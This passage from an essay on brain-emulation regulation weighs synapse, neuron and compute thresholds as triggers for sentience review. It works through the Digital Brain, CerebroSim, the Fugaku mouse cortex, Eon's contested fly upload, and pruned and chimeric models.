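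The spread in estimates of the human total hardly matters for a limit meant to catch smaller brains, because every estimate is far above it. It matters a good deal if the limit is a fraction of the human total. If review started at a thousandth of that total, the limit would be somewhere between 100 billion and 520 billion synapses. A mouse brain has a volume of about 500 cubic millimetres. It would have 250 billion synapses at the density Zanichelli and colleagues give, which is 500 million per cubic millimetre. Staffler, Berning and colleagues (2017), in *SynEM, automated synapse detection for connectomics*, put the density of mammalian cortex nearer a billion, which would give the mouse 500 billion. Both calculations treat the whole brain as if it were cortex. Whether a mouse emulation needed review would depend on which estimates the regulator picked.

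Synapse numbers also fall as people grow up. In 1979 the neurologist Peter Huttenlocher reported that synapse density in part of the frontal cortex peaks at age one or two, at about 50% above the adult average, and declines until about 16. Part of this decline happens because the growing brain spreads its synapses over more tissue. But a two-year-old's brain is already about four-fifths of its adult size, so as a crude estimate, a toddler has a fifth more synapses in that region than an adult.

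A fixed limit in that gap would cover an emulation of the toddler but exempt an emulation of the adult. Other mammals also lose synapses as they mature, so a limit near the mouse total could cover emulations of young mice but not of old ones. The loss is also evidence against using synapse counts as the measure, since teenagers lose synapses for years and nobody thinks they become less able to suffer.

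### What a synapse count leaves out

A synapse count, like the wiring diagram it comes from, doesn't include how strongly each synapse acts, so a model with every strength set to zero would have as many synapses as a working one. In the fly, the images used to map the wiring don't even show clearly whether a synapse excites or inhibits the next neuron.

The fly totals also exclude gap junctions, which are direct electrical connections between neurons. Scheffer and colleagues explain that gap junctions are hard to detect with this kind of imaging even under the best conditions, and impossible to detect at the resolution they used to finish in a reasonable time. The counts also omit glia, the brain's other main type of cell.

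Of the things synapse counts leave out, neuromodulators probably matter most for sentience. These chemicals, such as dopamine, serotonin and the body's own opioids, can spread beyond a single synapse and change how whole groups of neurons behave. They play a large part in pain and mood, and drugs that act on them are among the most effective painkillers. Zanichelli and colleagues say that most models still leave them out. Two emulations could therefore have the same number of synapses even if only one included anything like the chemistry of pain.

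Searches found no study relating synapse counts to sentience, within one species or across several. Such a study would have very little data at present. Bates and colleagues report that, apart from the fruit fly, only worms, sea squirts and comb jellies have complete connectomes. There is no whole-brain synapse count for the bumblebees that weighed heat against sugar, or for any fish, bird or mammal, so a regulator can't check whether animals that show signs of pain have more synapses than those that don't.

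## What do simulations that already reach human-scale counts show?

Another way to test a size limit is to apply it to existing brain simulations. Two of them have as many neurons as a human brain but copy very little of any particular brain, less than several much smaller models do.

### The Digital Brain

The earlier of the two, the Digital Brain, came from Fudan University in Shanghai. *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain* (Lu, Du and colleagues, 2022) describes a model with 86 billion neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses, run on 14,012 graphics chips (GPUs). Simulating one second of brain activity took 65 seconds when the neurons fired about 7 times per second, 79 seconds at 15 times per second and 119 seconds at 30.

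The team based the simulation on an MRI scan of Jianfeng Feng, the paper's corresponding author. They divided his brain into 23,863 cubes, or voxels, each 3 millimetres wide, and assigned neurons to each voxel in proportion to its grey matter. They used a second kind of scan, which traces bundles of nerve fibres, to set the odds that neurons in one voxel connect to neurons in another. A program then drew the individual connections at random according to those odds.

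The average voxel in the cortex contains about 834,000 neurons, six times as many as in a fly's whole brain, and the scans do not show how those neurons connect to one another. Lu and colleagues therefore gave every cortical voxel the same kind of layered circuit, based mainly on the anatomy of the cat's visual cortex. Voxels elsewhere contain random networks of excitatory neurons, which make other neurons more likely to fire, and inhibitory neurons, which make them less likely to fire.

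The Digital Brain contains far less measured wiring than its size suggests. The scans used to build it found links between about 0.72% of the possible pairs of voxels, or roughly 2 million pairs. The map of the female fly has more, with 2.7 million connected pairs of neurons, even though the Digital Brain has about 600,000 times as many neurons as the fly.

Even the model's synapse total is unclear. Neurons in the cortex receive 1,000 inputs on average and those in the cerebellum 100, which adds up to about 24 trillion connections, half the stated total. Each connection uses two types of receptor, so the team may have counted it as two synapses. The model would exceed a limit of 30 trillion synapses if each connection counts as two, but not if it counts as one.

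The best evidence that the Digital Brain resembles a real one is its match with fMRI scans, which track blood flow as a sign of brain activity. The model's simulated signals had an average correlation of 0.93 with Feng's while he was resting. But an algorithm kept adjusting the strength of the model's synapses to make its signals follow his, so the close match mainly shows that the model has enough adjustable settings. The researchers did this fitting on a version with 200 million neurons and about 100 synapses per neuron, then scaled the settings up.

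In a second, harder test, one of the researchers looked at 30 pictures in a scanner and rated how pleasant each one was. The team inferred from the scans what input the visual cortex had received, fed that input to the model and let the activity spread. The average correlation across the brain fell to 0.53, and it was lowest in the brainstem (0.35) and the structures beneath the cortex (0.37). The midbrain theories of consciousness concern this part of the brain, which the model represents only with random networks.

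The team could also predict the ratings from the model's activity, with a correlation of 0.575. The predictions came from a separate statistical formula that the researchers had trained on scans of the real brain, so the correlation doesn't mean the model liked any of the pictures.

Lu and colleagues acknowledge that their model omits signal delays along nerve fibres, learning in the synapses, and many of the brain's receptors and ion channels. They also warn that the model's match with the scans is only limited evidence of its scientific value.

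### CerebroSim and the synapses that nobody stores

Feng, Lyu and colleagues (2026) report in *CerebroSim* a simulation with the same number of neurons but about twice as many synapses, 100 trillion. The team, from Sun Yat-sen University, ran it on 18,432 nodes (separate computers) of the LineShine supercomputer in Shenzhen.

The method is much the same as in the Digital Brain. MRI data determine the number of neurons in each voxel and the odds of a connection between voxels, and the neurons are point neurons. Connection strengths and delays are drawn at random and never change. The paper compares the firing of 5,638 neurons under "normal" and "epilepsy" settings, but it doesn't test the whole model against anyone's brain scans. Feng and colleagues acknowledge an "apparent mismatch" between the output of such simulations and fMRI signals. They report that their main runs took about 48 minutes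 of computing but not how much brain time those runs simulated, so the slowdown is unknown.

CerebroSim's most important feature for a synapse limit is that it can run without storing its synapses. A computer's random number generator always produces the same sequence if it starts from the same number, called a seed. CerebroSim uses this repeatability in four steps.

1. A neuron fires.
2. The program combines the neuron's identity number with a few other values to make a seed.
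3. The generator turns the seed into a list of the neuron's synapses, including the target, strength and delay of each one.
4. The program delivers the signals and discards the list. When the neuron fires again, the same list comes back.

In a test on 144 nodes, covering 0.78% of the brain, this method and a more compact index together cut memory use to 21.8% of the original. Feng and colleagues don't say outright whether the full run used it.

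Regenerating the wiring from a seed works only because a random recipe produced it. No short recipe reproduces a real fly's connectome, so a fly model has to store it. A model that learned would also have to store every change to its synapses, because the seed contains no record of them. The simulation with the most synapses so far was therefore possible partly because its synapses hold so little information.

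A synapse count should include synapses that a simulation regenerates when needed and then discards, as well as those it stores in memory. If a laboratory ran the same model once with stored synapses and once with regenerated ones, every neuron would fire at the same moment in both runs, apart from rounding errors. It is hard to see why one run would be more likely to involve suffering than the other, yet a rule that counted only stored synapses would give the second run a lower count. People who think consciousness depends on the physical hardware might disagree, but they have little reason to count simulated synapses at all.

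Counting regenerated synapses creates a different problem. A few lines of code can specify a quadrillion random synapses, and the computer never has to generate the ones that belong to silent neurons. The total then reflects only a number the programmer chose. Counting connected pairs of neurons instead would deal with laboratories that merge synapses, but it wouldn't solve this problem, because a program can regenerate the pairs too.

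### Smaller models that copy more

In November 2025 the Allen Institute, a research organisation in Seattle, announced a simulation of the whole mouse cortex on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku. It has between 9 and 10 million neurons, 26 billion synapses and 86 connected regions. The team built it from the institute's measurements of mouse cell types and the connections between brain areas. Unlike the two human-scale simulations, it uses compartment models, which track the electrical state of many separate parts of each neuron.

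That detail takes a lot of computing power. According to Feng and colleagues, the Fugaku run used 145,728 nodes, or about 60 neurons per node, whereas CerebroSim simulated almost 5 million per node. The machines are different, so the comparison is rough, but it explains part of the pattern, because a laboratory can use a supercomputer to simulate more neurons or more detailed ones.

The Fugaku model doesn't reproduce any real mouse's wiring, because no one has mapped a whole mouse cortex synapse by synapse. It also has no midbrain or body. But on theories that place experience in the cortex, it is a more serious candidate for having experience than either human-scale model, because its neurons behave more like real ones.

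The fruit fly models use the wiring of real fly brains. Schons reports that when Shiu's team activated the sugar-sensing neurons in its 2024 model, activity spread through the network in a pattern that matched recordings from real flies reasonably well. Much of this result came from the wiring, whereas the Digital Brain's settings were fitted to the scans it was meant to match. But the fly model covers only a small part of what a fly does.

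Eon Systems, which connected this model to a virtual body, made a much bigger claim. In March 2026 its chief executive, Michael Andregg, wrote that the company had "uploaded a fruit fly". *The Mousing Problem* (2026), a self-published preprint, accepted the claim and argued that digital suffering could now be a matter of measurement.

Independent specialists disagreed. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* explains how the demo works. Dust or sugar in the virtual world activates sensory neurons in the brain model, which then runs for 15 milliseconds. The software converts the activity of a few neurons that Eon chose by hand into commands such as "turn left" or "groom". Separate controllers, already built to produce walking, grooming and feeding, then move the body. The demo leaves out the nerve cord, which does much of this work in a real fly. The critics argue that a short script (groom if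 there is dust, feed if there is sugar, otherwise walk) would produce much the same video.

Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* adds that the brain activity on screen comes from a second model, of the fly's visual system, which doesn't steer the body. It argues that even a random number generator's output could look like fly behaviour after passing through such a capable body. To validate an emulation, researchers would have to compare its internal activity with a living fly's.

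Kenneth Hayworth, who advised Eon Systems, says in Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?* that he told the company not to claim an upload without very good evidence. Eon calls the fly "very much a work-in-progress" in *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026). The critics' account is convincing, and Eon concedes most of it in its technical post. The virtual body makes the fly look more complete than Shiu's model but adds nothing to the copied brain.

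### What a limit would stop

The table applies a mouse-scale limit of 70 million neurons and a human-scale limit of 86 billion. Reaching either number is enough to trigger the rule.

| Model | Neurons | Source of the wiring | Type of neuron | Mouse-scale limit | Human-scale limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shiu's fly (2024) | about 140,000 | A real fly's connectome | Point neuron | allowed | allowed |
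| Eon's fly (2026) | more than 125,000 | The same connectome | Point neuron | allowed | allowed |
| Fugaku mouse cortex (2025) | 9 to 10 million | Measurements pooled from many mice | Compartment model | allowed | allowed |
| Digital Brain | 86 billion | One man's MRI scans, then random | Point neuron | stopped | stopped |
| CerebroSim (2026) | 86 billion | MRI scans, then random | Point neuron | stopped | stopped |

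Both limits exclude the two models with the least measured wiring per neuron and allow all the others. The fly models reproduce the most wiring and the Fugaku model reproduces the most detail about each cell, so the models can't be ranked on a single scale of faithfulness. The human-scale models come last on both measures, and any large model built today has to use mostly invented wiring.

The human-scale limit also depends heavily on which estimate of the human neuron count a regulator chooses, because the estimates differ so much. A limit at the highest estimate, 99 billion, would not stop any simulation in the table.

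Older simulations fit the same pattern. *Digital Twin Brain* (Lu, Zeng and colleagues, 2023), the Fudan team's paper for a supercomputing prize, lists twelve earlier large simulations by other groups, six of which have more than 70 million neurons. One of the six is a model of the human cerebellum with 68 billion neurons. People born without a cerebellum can plainly suffer, so a model of the cerebellum alone is among the simulations least likely to suffer, but it would exceed a mouse-scale limit almost a thousand times over. Another is an IBM simulation with 65 billion neurons, which was used to test the design of a new kind of chip.

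### Accepting false alarms on purpose

Supporters of a limit can reply that some false alarms are acceptable. Nobody can prove that the Digital Brain feels nothing, and allowing a suffering system to run may be much worse than delaying a harmless one. Suppose a model has a probability *p* of being able to suffer, *H* is the harm that stopping it would prevent and *C* is the cost of stopping it. Stopping it is worthwhile if

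*p* × *H* > *C*

So even an unlikely harm (a small *p*) could justify a review if *C* is only a few weeks of paperwork.

*p* seems very low for the existing human-scale models because their builders made up nearly all the wiring and included almost none of the chemistry of pain. *H* is also limited, since Schons says the Digital Brain simulated only about five minutes of brain time.

Stopping these simulations would also have sacrificed fairly little. A ban at human scale would have prevented the two record-setting runs and delayed some engineering, such as better ways to move signals between thousands of chips. It wouldn't have affected the Digital Brain's match with Feng's scans, which came from the version with 200 million neurons. A mouse-scale ban would have stopped that version too, although the team might have managed with a smaller one, given its claim that the settings carry over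 between sizes. Neither human-scale project has yet produced a treatment or a medical discovery. Feng and colleagues mention epilepsy research and virtual drug testing only as future uses.

The reply is right that false alarms would do little harm, at least if they only lead to a review. Its case for their benefit is weaker. People usually accept more false alarms to get fewer misses, but these two limits would still miss any faithful fly emulation. To catch one, a regulator would have to lower the limit to about 100,000 neurons. That would cover all twelve older simulations and the Fugaku mouse cortex, which the Allen Institute hopes will let scientists study Alzheimer's disease and seizures without using real brain tissue for every experiment. The harm from false alarms would then include some experiments on living animals that a simulation might have replaced.

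A high limit is easier to defend if it is meant for the future. A faithful emulation of a human brain would have about as many neurons as CerebroSim, so a limit somewhat below 86 billion would cover it, and a board that started now would have procedures ready. But the board's first cases would all be random networks, and reviewing them would give it little practice at judging whether a copied brain can suffer.

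## Does a size limit still cover a pruned or chimeric model?

A size limit would stop the two human-scale simulations, although they copy very little of any brain. It can also wrongly exempt a model that copies an animal's brain closely but has fewer neurons than the animal. In a pruned model, the builders have removed or merged some neurons, connections or regions. A chimeric model combines parts of more than one species, or joins copied brain circuits to an artificial network.

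For years, modellers have pruned and combined brain models for practical reasons, so a pruned or chimeric model does not imply that anyone is evading a rule.

### Why modellers leave neurons out

Memory is often the tightest constraint. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a mouse model needs 15 to 30 kilobytes per neuron, or one to two terabytes for the whole brain. The largest graphics chip they mention holds 288 gigabytes, so a laboratory with one such chip could fit roughly 15 to 30% of a mouse brain.

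Joglekar, Chariker and colleagues (2019), in *A case study in the functional consequences of scaling the sizes*, point out that a model with 1% of the cortex's neurons per unit of area would let researchers simulate a region 100 times larger with similar resources, or the same region 100 times faster.

Modellers also leave out what they don't know. Current mapping projects aim for ten cubic millimetres of mouse brain, only 2 or 3% of the whole. Anyone who builds a model of the mouse brain now has to invent the rest of the wiring or leave it out.

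An inspector may not be able to tell that a model has been cut down from a larger one. In *Influence of different types of downscaling on a cortical microcircuit model* (2013), van Albada, Schrader and colleagues complain that modellers often shrink networks without mentioning the resulting limitations. A regulator could at least require laboratories to disclose what they removed, which would be a small burden.

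### A mouse without a cerebellum

Suppose an ethics board adopts the 50-million-neuron limit, which covers a complete mouse. If about 60% of the mouse's 70 million neurons are in the cerebellum, that region holds 42 million. A laboratory studying vision has little reason to include it, so it builds the rest:

70 million − 42 million = 28 million

This model falls 22 million neurons below the limit and is therefore exempt, even though its cortex, midbrain and brainstem are intact. People born without a cerebellum feel pain, so the model's lack of one is a poor reason to worry less about it.

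The result doesn't depend much on the 60% figure, because the model falls below the limit once it loses 20 million neurons, fewer than half of those in the cerebellum. Even if a mouse had 81 million neurons, the top of the range suggested earlier, the pruned model would have about 32 million.

The board could lower the limit to 25 million. The laboratory might then leave out the regions that process smell, or thin out the cortex, again for ordinary reasons, and the board would have to lower the limit once more.

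### What counts as a whole brain?

Another option is to apply the rule to any "whole-brain" emulation, whatever its size, but that term has no standard definition. The 2025 survey requires 90% of an animal's neurons in its full text, while its website requires 95% of the neurons and 95% of the brain's volume. For a mouse, the neuron thresholds are 63 million and 66.5 million. Both definitions are meant for describing scientific progress, and both would exempt the mouse emulation without a cerebellum, which has only 40% of the neurons.

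The definitions would also include some odd models. An elephant's cerebellum contains 97.5% of its neurons, so a model of the cerebellum alone would have enough neurons to meet either definition, although the volume condition would exclude it. In humans, less than 1% of neurons are outside the cortex and cerebellum, so a human model could lack a brainstem and midbrain and still meet both neuron thresholds.

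These percentages are a poor guide to experience, as people who have lost half of their cortex show. Surgeons sometimes treat severe epilepsy, mostly in children, by removing or disconnecting one cerebral hemisphere. The patients usually lose fine control of one hand and half of their field of vision, and many have lasting difficulties with learning. But they are awake, talk about what they feel, and can be in pain like anyone else.

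The human cortex has about 16.3 billion neurons, so a patient who has lost half of it is missing roughly 8.2 billion, or 9.5% of the 86 billion in the brain. An exact emulation of that patient would have about 90.5% as many neurons as a typical human brain. It would be a whole-brain model by the 90% definition and a partial one by the 95% definition, though the patient's capacity to suffer is the same either way. The emulation would be complete compared with the patient's own brain, so a legal definition would have to specify which comparison applies.

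People with only one cerebral hemisphere are good evidence that a model with half a cortex could still be a sentience candidate, but they don't show that pruning is always harmless to experience. A child's remaining hemisphere has years to reorganise, whereas a model with fixed connections can't. Studies of people missing either a cerebellum or a hemisphere also provide limited evidence about a model missing both, since hardly anyone lacks both.

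In many of these operations, surgeons leave the disconnected tissue in the skull with its blood supply. The patient keeps nearly all of their neurons but is affected much as if the hemisphere were gone. A modeller could likewise disconnect a region but leave its neurons running. A neuron count would then overstate the size of the working network. Nobody knows whether the isolated region would have experiences of its own.

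### Thinning a network evenly

A laboratory can also keep every region and use fewer neurons in each. In *Scalability of Asynchronous Networks*, van Albada, Helias and Diesmann (2015) worked out how far a network can shrink before it stops behaving like the original. They studied networks of simple neurons that fire irregularly, as neurons in the cortex do.

Suppose each neuron has *K* incoming connections from the rest of the network, each of strength *J*. A neuron's average input from the network depends on *J* × *K*. If a modeller keeps only a fraction *κ* of the connections, multiplying the strength of each remaining connection by 1/*κ* leaves *J* × *K* unchanged.

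But the random variation in the input depends on *J*² × *K*, and this rises by a factor of 1/*κ*. A few strong inputs are noisier than many weak ones. To compensate, the modeller has to reduce the noise that the model receives from outside, which stands in for the parts of the brain that the model leaves out. This works until there is no outside noise left to remove, so the smallest possible fraction is

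*κ* = internal variance ÷ (internal variance + external variance)

In one example network, 27% of the variance came from outside the network, so the number of inputs per neuron could fall to 73% of the original. In the Potjans–Diesmann model of a patch of cortex, which has 77,169 neurons and about 300 million synapses, it could fall only to about 90%, from roughly 3,900 to 3,500 inputs per neuron.

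Below this limit, a modeller can usually still match the neurons' average firing rates, but the strength and timing of correlations between the firing of pairs of neurons change. Reducing the number of neurons also strengthens these correlations. Halving it roughly doubles them, although their pattern over time can stay the same if the number of inputs per neuron stays within its limit.

van Albada and colleagues stress that this doesn't imply a general minimum size for valid models. They recommend studying each network near its natural size to check the results of any smaller version. That is sensible scientific advice but awkward for a regulator, because a laboratory could confirm that its small mouse behaves like a mouse only by running something close to the full-size model that the limit covers.

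Joglekar and colleagues tested how much function survives in a smaller network. They took a realistic model of part of a monkey's primary visual cortex, with about 36,000 neurons in the layer that receives signals from the eyes, and thinned it by factors of 2 to 49 while keeping the outside input to each remaining neuron unchanged.

Without other adjustments, neurons in the half-size model still responded much more strongly to stripes at their preferred angle than to stripes at right angles to it. The quarter-size model lost this selectivity, and its excitatory neurons fired 150 to 300 times a second instead of about 15.

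The researchers then adjusted the strengths of the connections, which restored much of the function. At one-sixteenth of full size, neurons responded three times as strongly to their preferred angle, compared with four times in the original, and no connection strength had changed by more than a factor of about 2.4. At one forty-ninth of full size, neurons responded only twice as strongly to their preferred angle.

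| Size of the adjusted model | Response to preferred angle ÷ response at right angles | Gamma rhythm |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 4.0 | present |
| One quarter | 3.1 | weakened |
| One sixteenth | 3.0 | absent |
| One forty-ninth | 2.1 | absent |

The small models matched the original's firing rates but worked differently inside. The gamma rhythm, in which groups of neurons fire partly in step, had disappeared at one-sixteenth size. Most of the complex cells, which smooth out the responses of other neurons, were silent. The share of excitatory input that came from within the cortex fell from 84% in the full model to 11% in the smallest, so the network had become closer to a relay for signals from the eye.

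Whether thinning matters for experience depends on the theory of consciousness. Lamme ties conscious vision to feedback within the visual cortex, which thinning weakens, so on his view a small thinned model might be a weaker candidate for experience than its firing rates suggest. On the midbrain accounts, a change in the cortex matters less.

A mouse model with half the normal number of neurons in every region would have 35 million, so a 50-million limit would exempt it. The half-size patch of monkey cortex kept its basic function even without adjustment, though one patch can't show how such a mouse would behave. Sandberg would accept unrealistic electrical activity as evidence against a model's sentience. That might justify exempting a thinned model whose neurons fire ten times too fast, but not one whose builders had adjusted it properly.

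Pruning is a much smaller problem for a limit of 50 million neurons when the brain is far above it, like a human's, than when it is just above it, like a mouse's. A human model without its cerebellum still has about 17 billion neurons, 340 times the limit. Getting a complete human model under the limit by even thinning would mean shrinking it about 1,700-fold, and the monkey model had already deteriorated badly at 49-fold.

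### One neuron or nine hundred

In the cases so far, an inspector and the laboratory would at least agree on what counts as one neuron. They would no longer agree if a modeller replaced a neuron with something else that does its job.

Beniaguev, Segev and London (2020), in *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, measured how large an artificial network has to be to imitate one biological neuron. They first found that a network with one hidden unit could imitate an integrate-and-fire neuron, the simplest kind of point neuron. They then gave random synaptic input to a detailed compartment model of a large rat cortical neuron and trained artificial networks to predict, millisecond by millisecond, when the model neuron would fire.

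Only a network with seven layers of 128 units (896 in total) gave a good fit. It scored 0.991 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. ELSC's *In the Spotlight*, from the institute where the researchers work, accordingly estimates that it takes 600 to 900 artificial neurons to match one cortical neuron. Most of the difficulty came from NMDA receptors, whose effect at one synapse depends on the voltage and therefore on the activity of neighbouring synapses.

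A regulator can't use this number to convert between detailed neurons and artificial units, because it depends heavily on how the imitation is designed. The seven-layer network has about 9 million adjustable settings. *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron* (Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues, 2023) matched the same rat neuron with a single unit that keeps a set of slowly fading internal memories. One version needed 53,000 settings and another only 8,000. An inspector could therefore count the same rat neuron as one unit or as 896, even though the two imitations produce nearly the same output.

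A laboratory could have a good reason to choose the larger count, because the seven-layer network runs several orders of magnitude faster than the detailed simulation it replaces. Replacing each of the 9 to 10 million detailed neurons in the Fugaku mouse cortex with such a network would produce a model with 8 to 9 billion units. A limit of 50 million units would allow the original model but prohibit the imitation, although their neurons would fire at nearly the same moments.

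A modeller can also make the opposite swap, using fewer units with more computation in each. The experiments in *The Computational Value of Sensory-Aligned Receptive Fields Depends on Neuronal Expressivity* (2026) vary the complexity of each unit and the number of units separately. A limit on the number of units doesn't restrict how complex each one is.

Even the detailed models have no fixed size. They can start with thousands of compartments per neuron, and modellers merge these to save computing time, which doesn't change the neuron count. Linssen and Koene (2025), in *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity” Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, report that the error grows gradually as the number of compartments falls, and that there are no well-established rules for how many are enough.

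At the far end are population models, which have no individual neurons. They treat a whole group of cells as one quantity, such as its average firing rate *r*. A simple version is

*τ* d*r*/d*t* = −*r* + *F*(*wr* + *I*)

where *w* is how strongly the group excites itself, *I* is the input from elsewhere, *F* converts total input into a firing rate, and *τ* sets how quickly the group responds. The same equation can represent a thousand neurons or a billion. Dividing the mouse cortex into 86 regions, as the Fugaku model does, with one excitatory and one inhibitory group in each, would take 172 equations. The neuron count would be zero.

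Exempting a model with no neurons is probably right. It is less detailed than the point-neuron model that Zanichelli and colleagues require for a minimal emulation, and it can't contain the pathway from a particular pain receptor to a particular cell. It also leaves out the irregularities that finite networks generate themselves. In one example from van Albada and colleagues, these remain the main source of correlations in networks of up to about 100 million neurons, more than a mouse has. The reason for the exemption is this lost detail, whereas a model with 28 million real neurons would pass under the same limit for a very different reason.

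### Brains from more than one source

A pruned model is based on one animal, so a species rule can cover it if "most of the brain" means regions, not neurons. If it meant neurons, the rule would not count the mouse model without a cerebellum as a mouse, because that model has 40% of a mouse's neurons. Chimeric models are harder to cover with either a species rule or a size limit.

Suppose a laboratory adds circuits copied from human cortex to that 28-million-neuron mouse model, perhaps to study a human disease. If it adds 20 million human neurons, the model has 48 million and is exempt from the size limit, but a species rule still covers it as a mouse because most of it came from one. If it adds 30 million, the model has 58 million and the size limit stops it. But if most of its connections are then human, the species rule no longer covers it as a mouse. It doesn't count as a human either,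 because it copies about 0.03% of a human brain and no human midbrain.

A human cortical neuron also seems to do more than a rat's. According to *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons*, artificial networks like those Beniaguev and colleagues used predict human neurons less accurately than rat neurons, whatever the network's depth. This is partly because human neurons have larger and more complex branches. A neuron count gives both equal weight. It isn't clear that a regulator should weight them differently, because a neuron that is harder to imitate isn't known to contribute more to feeling.

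*Crossing Neural Boundaries* (Kai, 2026), an essay by a neuroscience student at Santa Clara University, describes an experiment that Sergiu Pasca's team reported in 2022. The researchers transplanted human cortical organoids, small balls of brain tissue grown from stem cells, into the region of newborn rats' brains that handles touch. Over several months the human neurons connected to the rats' circuits. Touching a rat's whiskers activated the human neurons, and activating them with light changed the rat's behaviour.

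Under animal law, this rat is a rat with a transplant and keeps whatever protection a rat has. Kai finds that the main international guidelines on stem cell research say little specifically about transplanting human brain cells. He proposes increasing an animal's protection as it acquires new mental capacities. His suggested checks include recording brain activity, testing whether the animal recognises itself in a mirror, and looking for signs of the structures needed for pain.

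Kai also writes that such animals can't yet be conscious, which makes sense only if he means conscious in a human way, since an ordinary rat is already a sentience candidate. The rat's existing protection is therefore a minimum, and the question is how much to add. The mouse model with human circuits could have the same minimum if a rule treated it as a mouse with a transplant, but a transplant needs a host. The rat is the host because it was alive before the operation. For the software model, nobody can say whether 28 million mouse neurons received a human graft or 30 million human neurons received a mouse one.

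The second case joins an animal's brainstem and midbrain to an artificial network that replaces the cortex. Suppose the copied part has 10 million neurons and the network has 45 million units. If each unit counts as a neuron, the total is 55 million and the limit stops the model. The model is exempt if 900 units count as one neuron, since the network then adds only 50,000, or if artificial units don't count at all.

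A species rule would probably exempt this model too, because the model copies only a small part of the animal's brain. That is a bad result if the midbrain accounts are right, because this would then be one of the most worrying models in the section. It would also have a working brainstem that regulates arousal, which is the kind of structure Birch looks for in lab-grown tissue. Asking the model whether it is sentient wouldn't settle the question if the attached network had learned from human writing.

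The third case is a model that pools several species, which some models already do to a limited extent. The Potjans–Diesmann model mixes cat and rat data, and its users don't consider this a defect. *Simulating the Cortical Microcircuit Significantly Faster Than Real Time* describes it as a patch of about one square millimetre of "early mammalian sensory cortex", without naming a species. The reasoning is that the cortex is about a thousand times larger in humans than in mice, but its local structure is much the same. The Digital Brain also pools species, placing circuits based on a cat's within the outline of one man's brain.

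If that reasoning is correct, a pooled model the size of a mouse cortex would be a fair approximation of one. Its size would be more informative than usual, and a species label would add little. But a patch with 77,169 neurons should not worry anyone, and although a neuron limit would exempt it, a limit of 200 million synapses would prohibit it. A rule for a particular species can't be applied to a model that combines data from several. A law covering all vertebrates would work better, because every donor was a mammal and nobody would have to decide whether the model counts as a cat or a rat.

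| Model | Neurons counted | 50-million limit | Species rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse without a cerebellum | 28 million | exempt | a mouse, if "most" refers to regions |
| Mouse at half density | 35 million | exempt | a mouse |
| Population model of mouse cortex | none | exempt | unclear, since it copies no cells |
| Mouse with 20 million human neurons | 48 million | exempt | a mouse |
| Mouse with 30 million human neurons | 58 million | stopped | neither mouse nor human |
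| Mouse brainstem with an artificial network | 10 to 55 million | depends on how units count | exempt |
| Pooled cat and rat cortex | 77,169 | exempt | no species |

### Can better drafting fix this?

One remedy is to count the neurons in the source brain instead of the model. Every mouse-derived model on the list would then count as 70 million neurons, however much its builders had removed or merged. This solves most of the pruning problem, and an inspector can apply it before anyone runs the model.

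Counting a partial model as a whole brain has the same drawback as a species rule, because a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex would count as 70 million neurons, the number in the entire mouse brain. Requiring a minimum share of the animal's neurons would fix that but could again exempt a mouse model without a cerebellum. The minimum would have to apply to particular regions, such as the midbrain and cortex, so regulators would have to decide which regions matter for feeling.

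Counting neurons in the source brain also turns the size rule into a species rule. Every mouse has about 70 million neurons, so a 50-million-neuron limit on source brains is the same as a list of animals that includes mice, chickens and humans but not flies or guppies. The rule would not help people who wanted a size limit to avoid arguing about species. It might still be worth having, since it could cover an unlisted species automatically once someone had counted its neurons.

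For a model with several sources, a regulator could apply the strictest rule that fits any part of it. The mouse with human circuits would be protected like a human emulation, and the copied brainstem like a mouse emulation. This would cover both worrying chimeras without anyone having to decide which part is the host. It would also be hard to evade, since adding material from another species could never loosen the rules.

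Taken literally, though, the rule is far too broad. A fly model that borrowed one measurement from a human neuron would count as human, and engineers who use the Potjans–Diesmann model to test the speed of new chips would need the permission required for experiments on cats. The rule should count only parts that meet a minimum size or function. A copied brainstem should count despite its small size, but a square millimetre of cortex should not. A minimum number of neurons won't separate these cases correctly.

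The European directive on animal experiments excludes humans, so it can't supply the strictest rule for the human parts of a chimeric model. Research on human tissue depends on the donor's consent, and Kai argues that people who donate cells for one purpose haven't agreed to other uses. The same seems true of someone whose brain scan is later used in a chimeric model.

The remaining option is to test what the model does, regardless of its parts. Linssen and Koene propose a standard set of tests for emulations, covering both the activity of the simulated neurons and the skills of the emulated individual. They define fidelity as how closely the model's behaviour matches that of the original, or of a typical brain. Modellers could then choose the level of detail that scores best within their budget. Linssen and Koene want law and ethical guidelines to recommend a minimum set of tests.

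This handles pruning well in principle, because the number of neurons doesn't matter if the model still behaves like a mouse. But the result depends on which tests are on the list. For example, the monkey cortex model at one-sixteenth size would pass a test of firing rates but fail a test of gamma rhythms. Zanichelli and colleagues find that the field has no standard evaluation criteria yet, so a regulator has none to adopt.

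Fidelity is also the wrong thing to test for a sentience rule, because a poor copy might still suffer. Linssen and Koene designed their tests to tell customers and scientists how good a copy is. The accountant born without a cerebellum had back pain, but an emulation of her would do worse than a typical person on tests of balance. Tests for such a rule should check whether damage signals reach the rest of the brain and change what the model does, as the 2021 review of crabs and octopuses did. A chimeric model would need this kind of test, since there is no original animal to compare it with.

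Such tests require running the model, so a board can't use them to decide whether a laboratory may switch it on. The board could allow a short first run with the damage signals disconnected and look for general signs, such as a brainstem that regulates arousal. But it couldn't test the response to damage without sending those signals, which might cause the model pain.

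## How do compute thresholds behave as a stand-in for brain size?

Neuron counts are hard to apply when a modeller can replace one neuron with 900 artificial units, or a million neurons with one equation. A rule that counts computing operations avoids this problem because nobody has to decide what each operation represents. Regulators have some experience with such rules, since the EU uses one to decide which large AI models need extra oversight.

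Compute is usually measured in floating-point operations, or FLOPs. A FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, such as multiplying two decimal numbers, and FLOP/s is the number a computer performs each second.

### The cost of running a brain model

A computer that simulates a brain has to keep updating the electrical state of every neuron. Each time a neuron fires, it also has to deliver the signal through that neuron's synapses. The cost of simulating one second of brain time is therefore roughly

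*N* × *a* + *S* × *r* × *b*

where *N* is the number of neurons, *a* is the number of operations needed to simulate one neuron for one second, *S* is the number of synapses, *r* is how many times a second the average neuron fires, and *b* is the number of operations needed to deliver one signal through one synapse.

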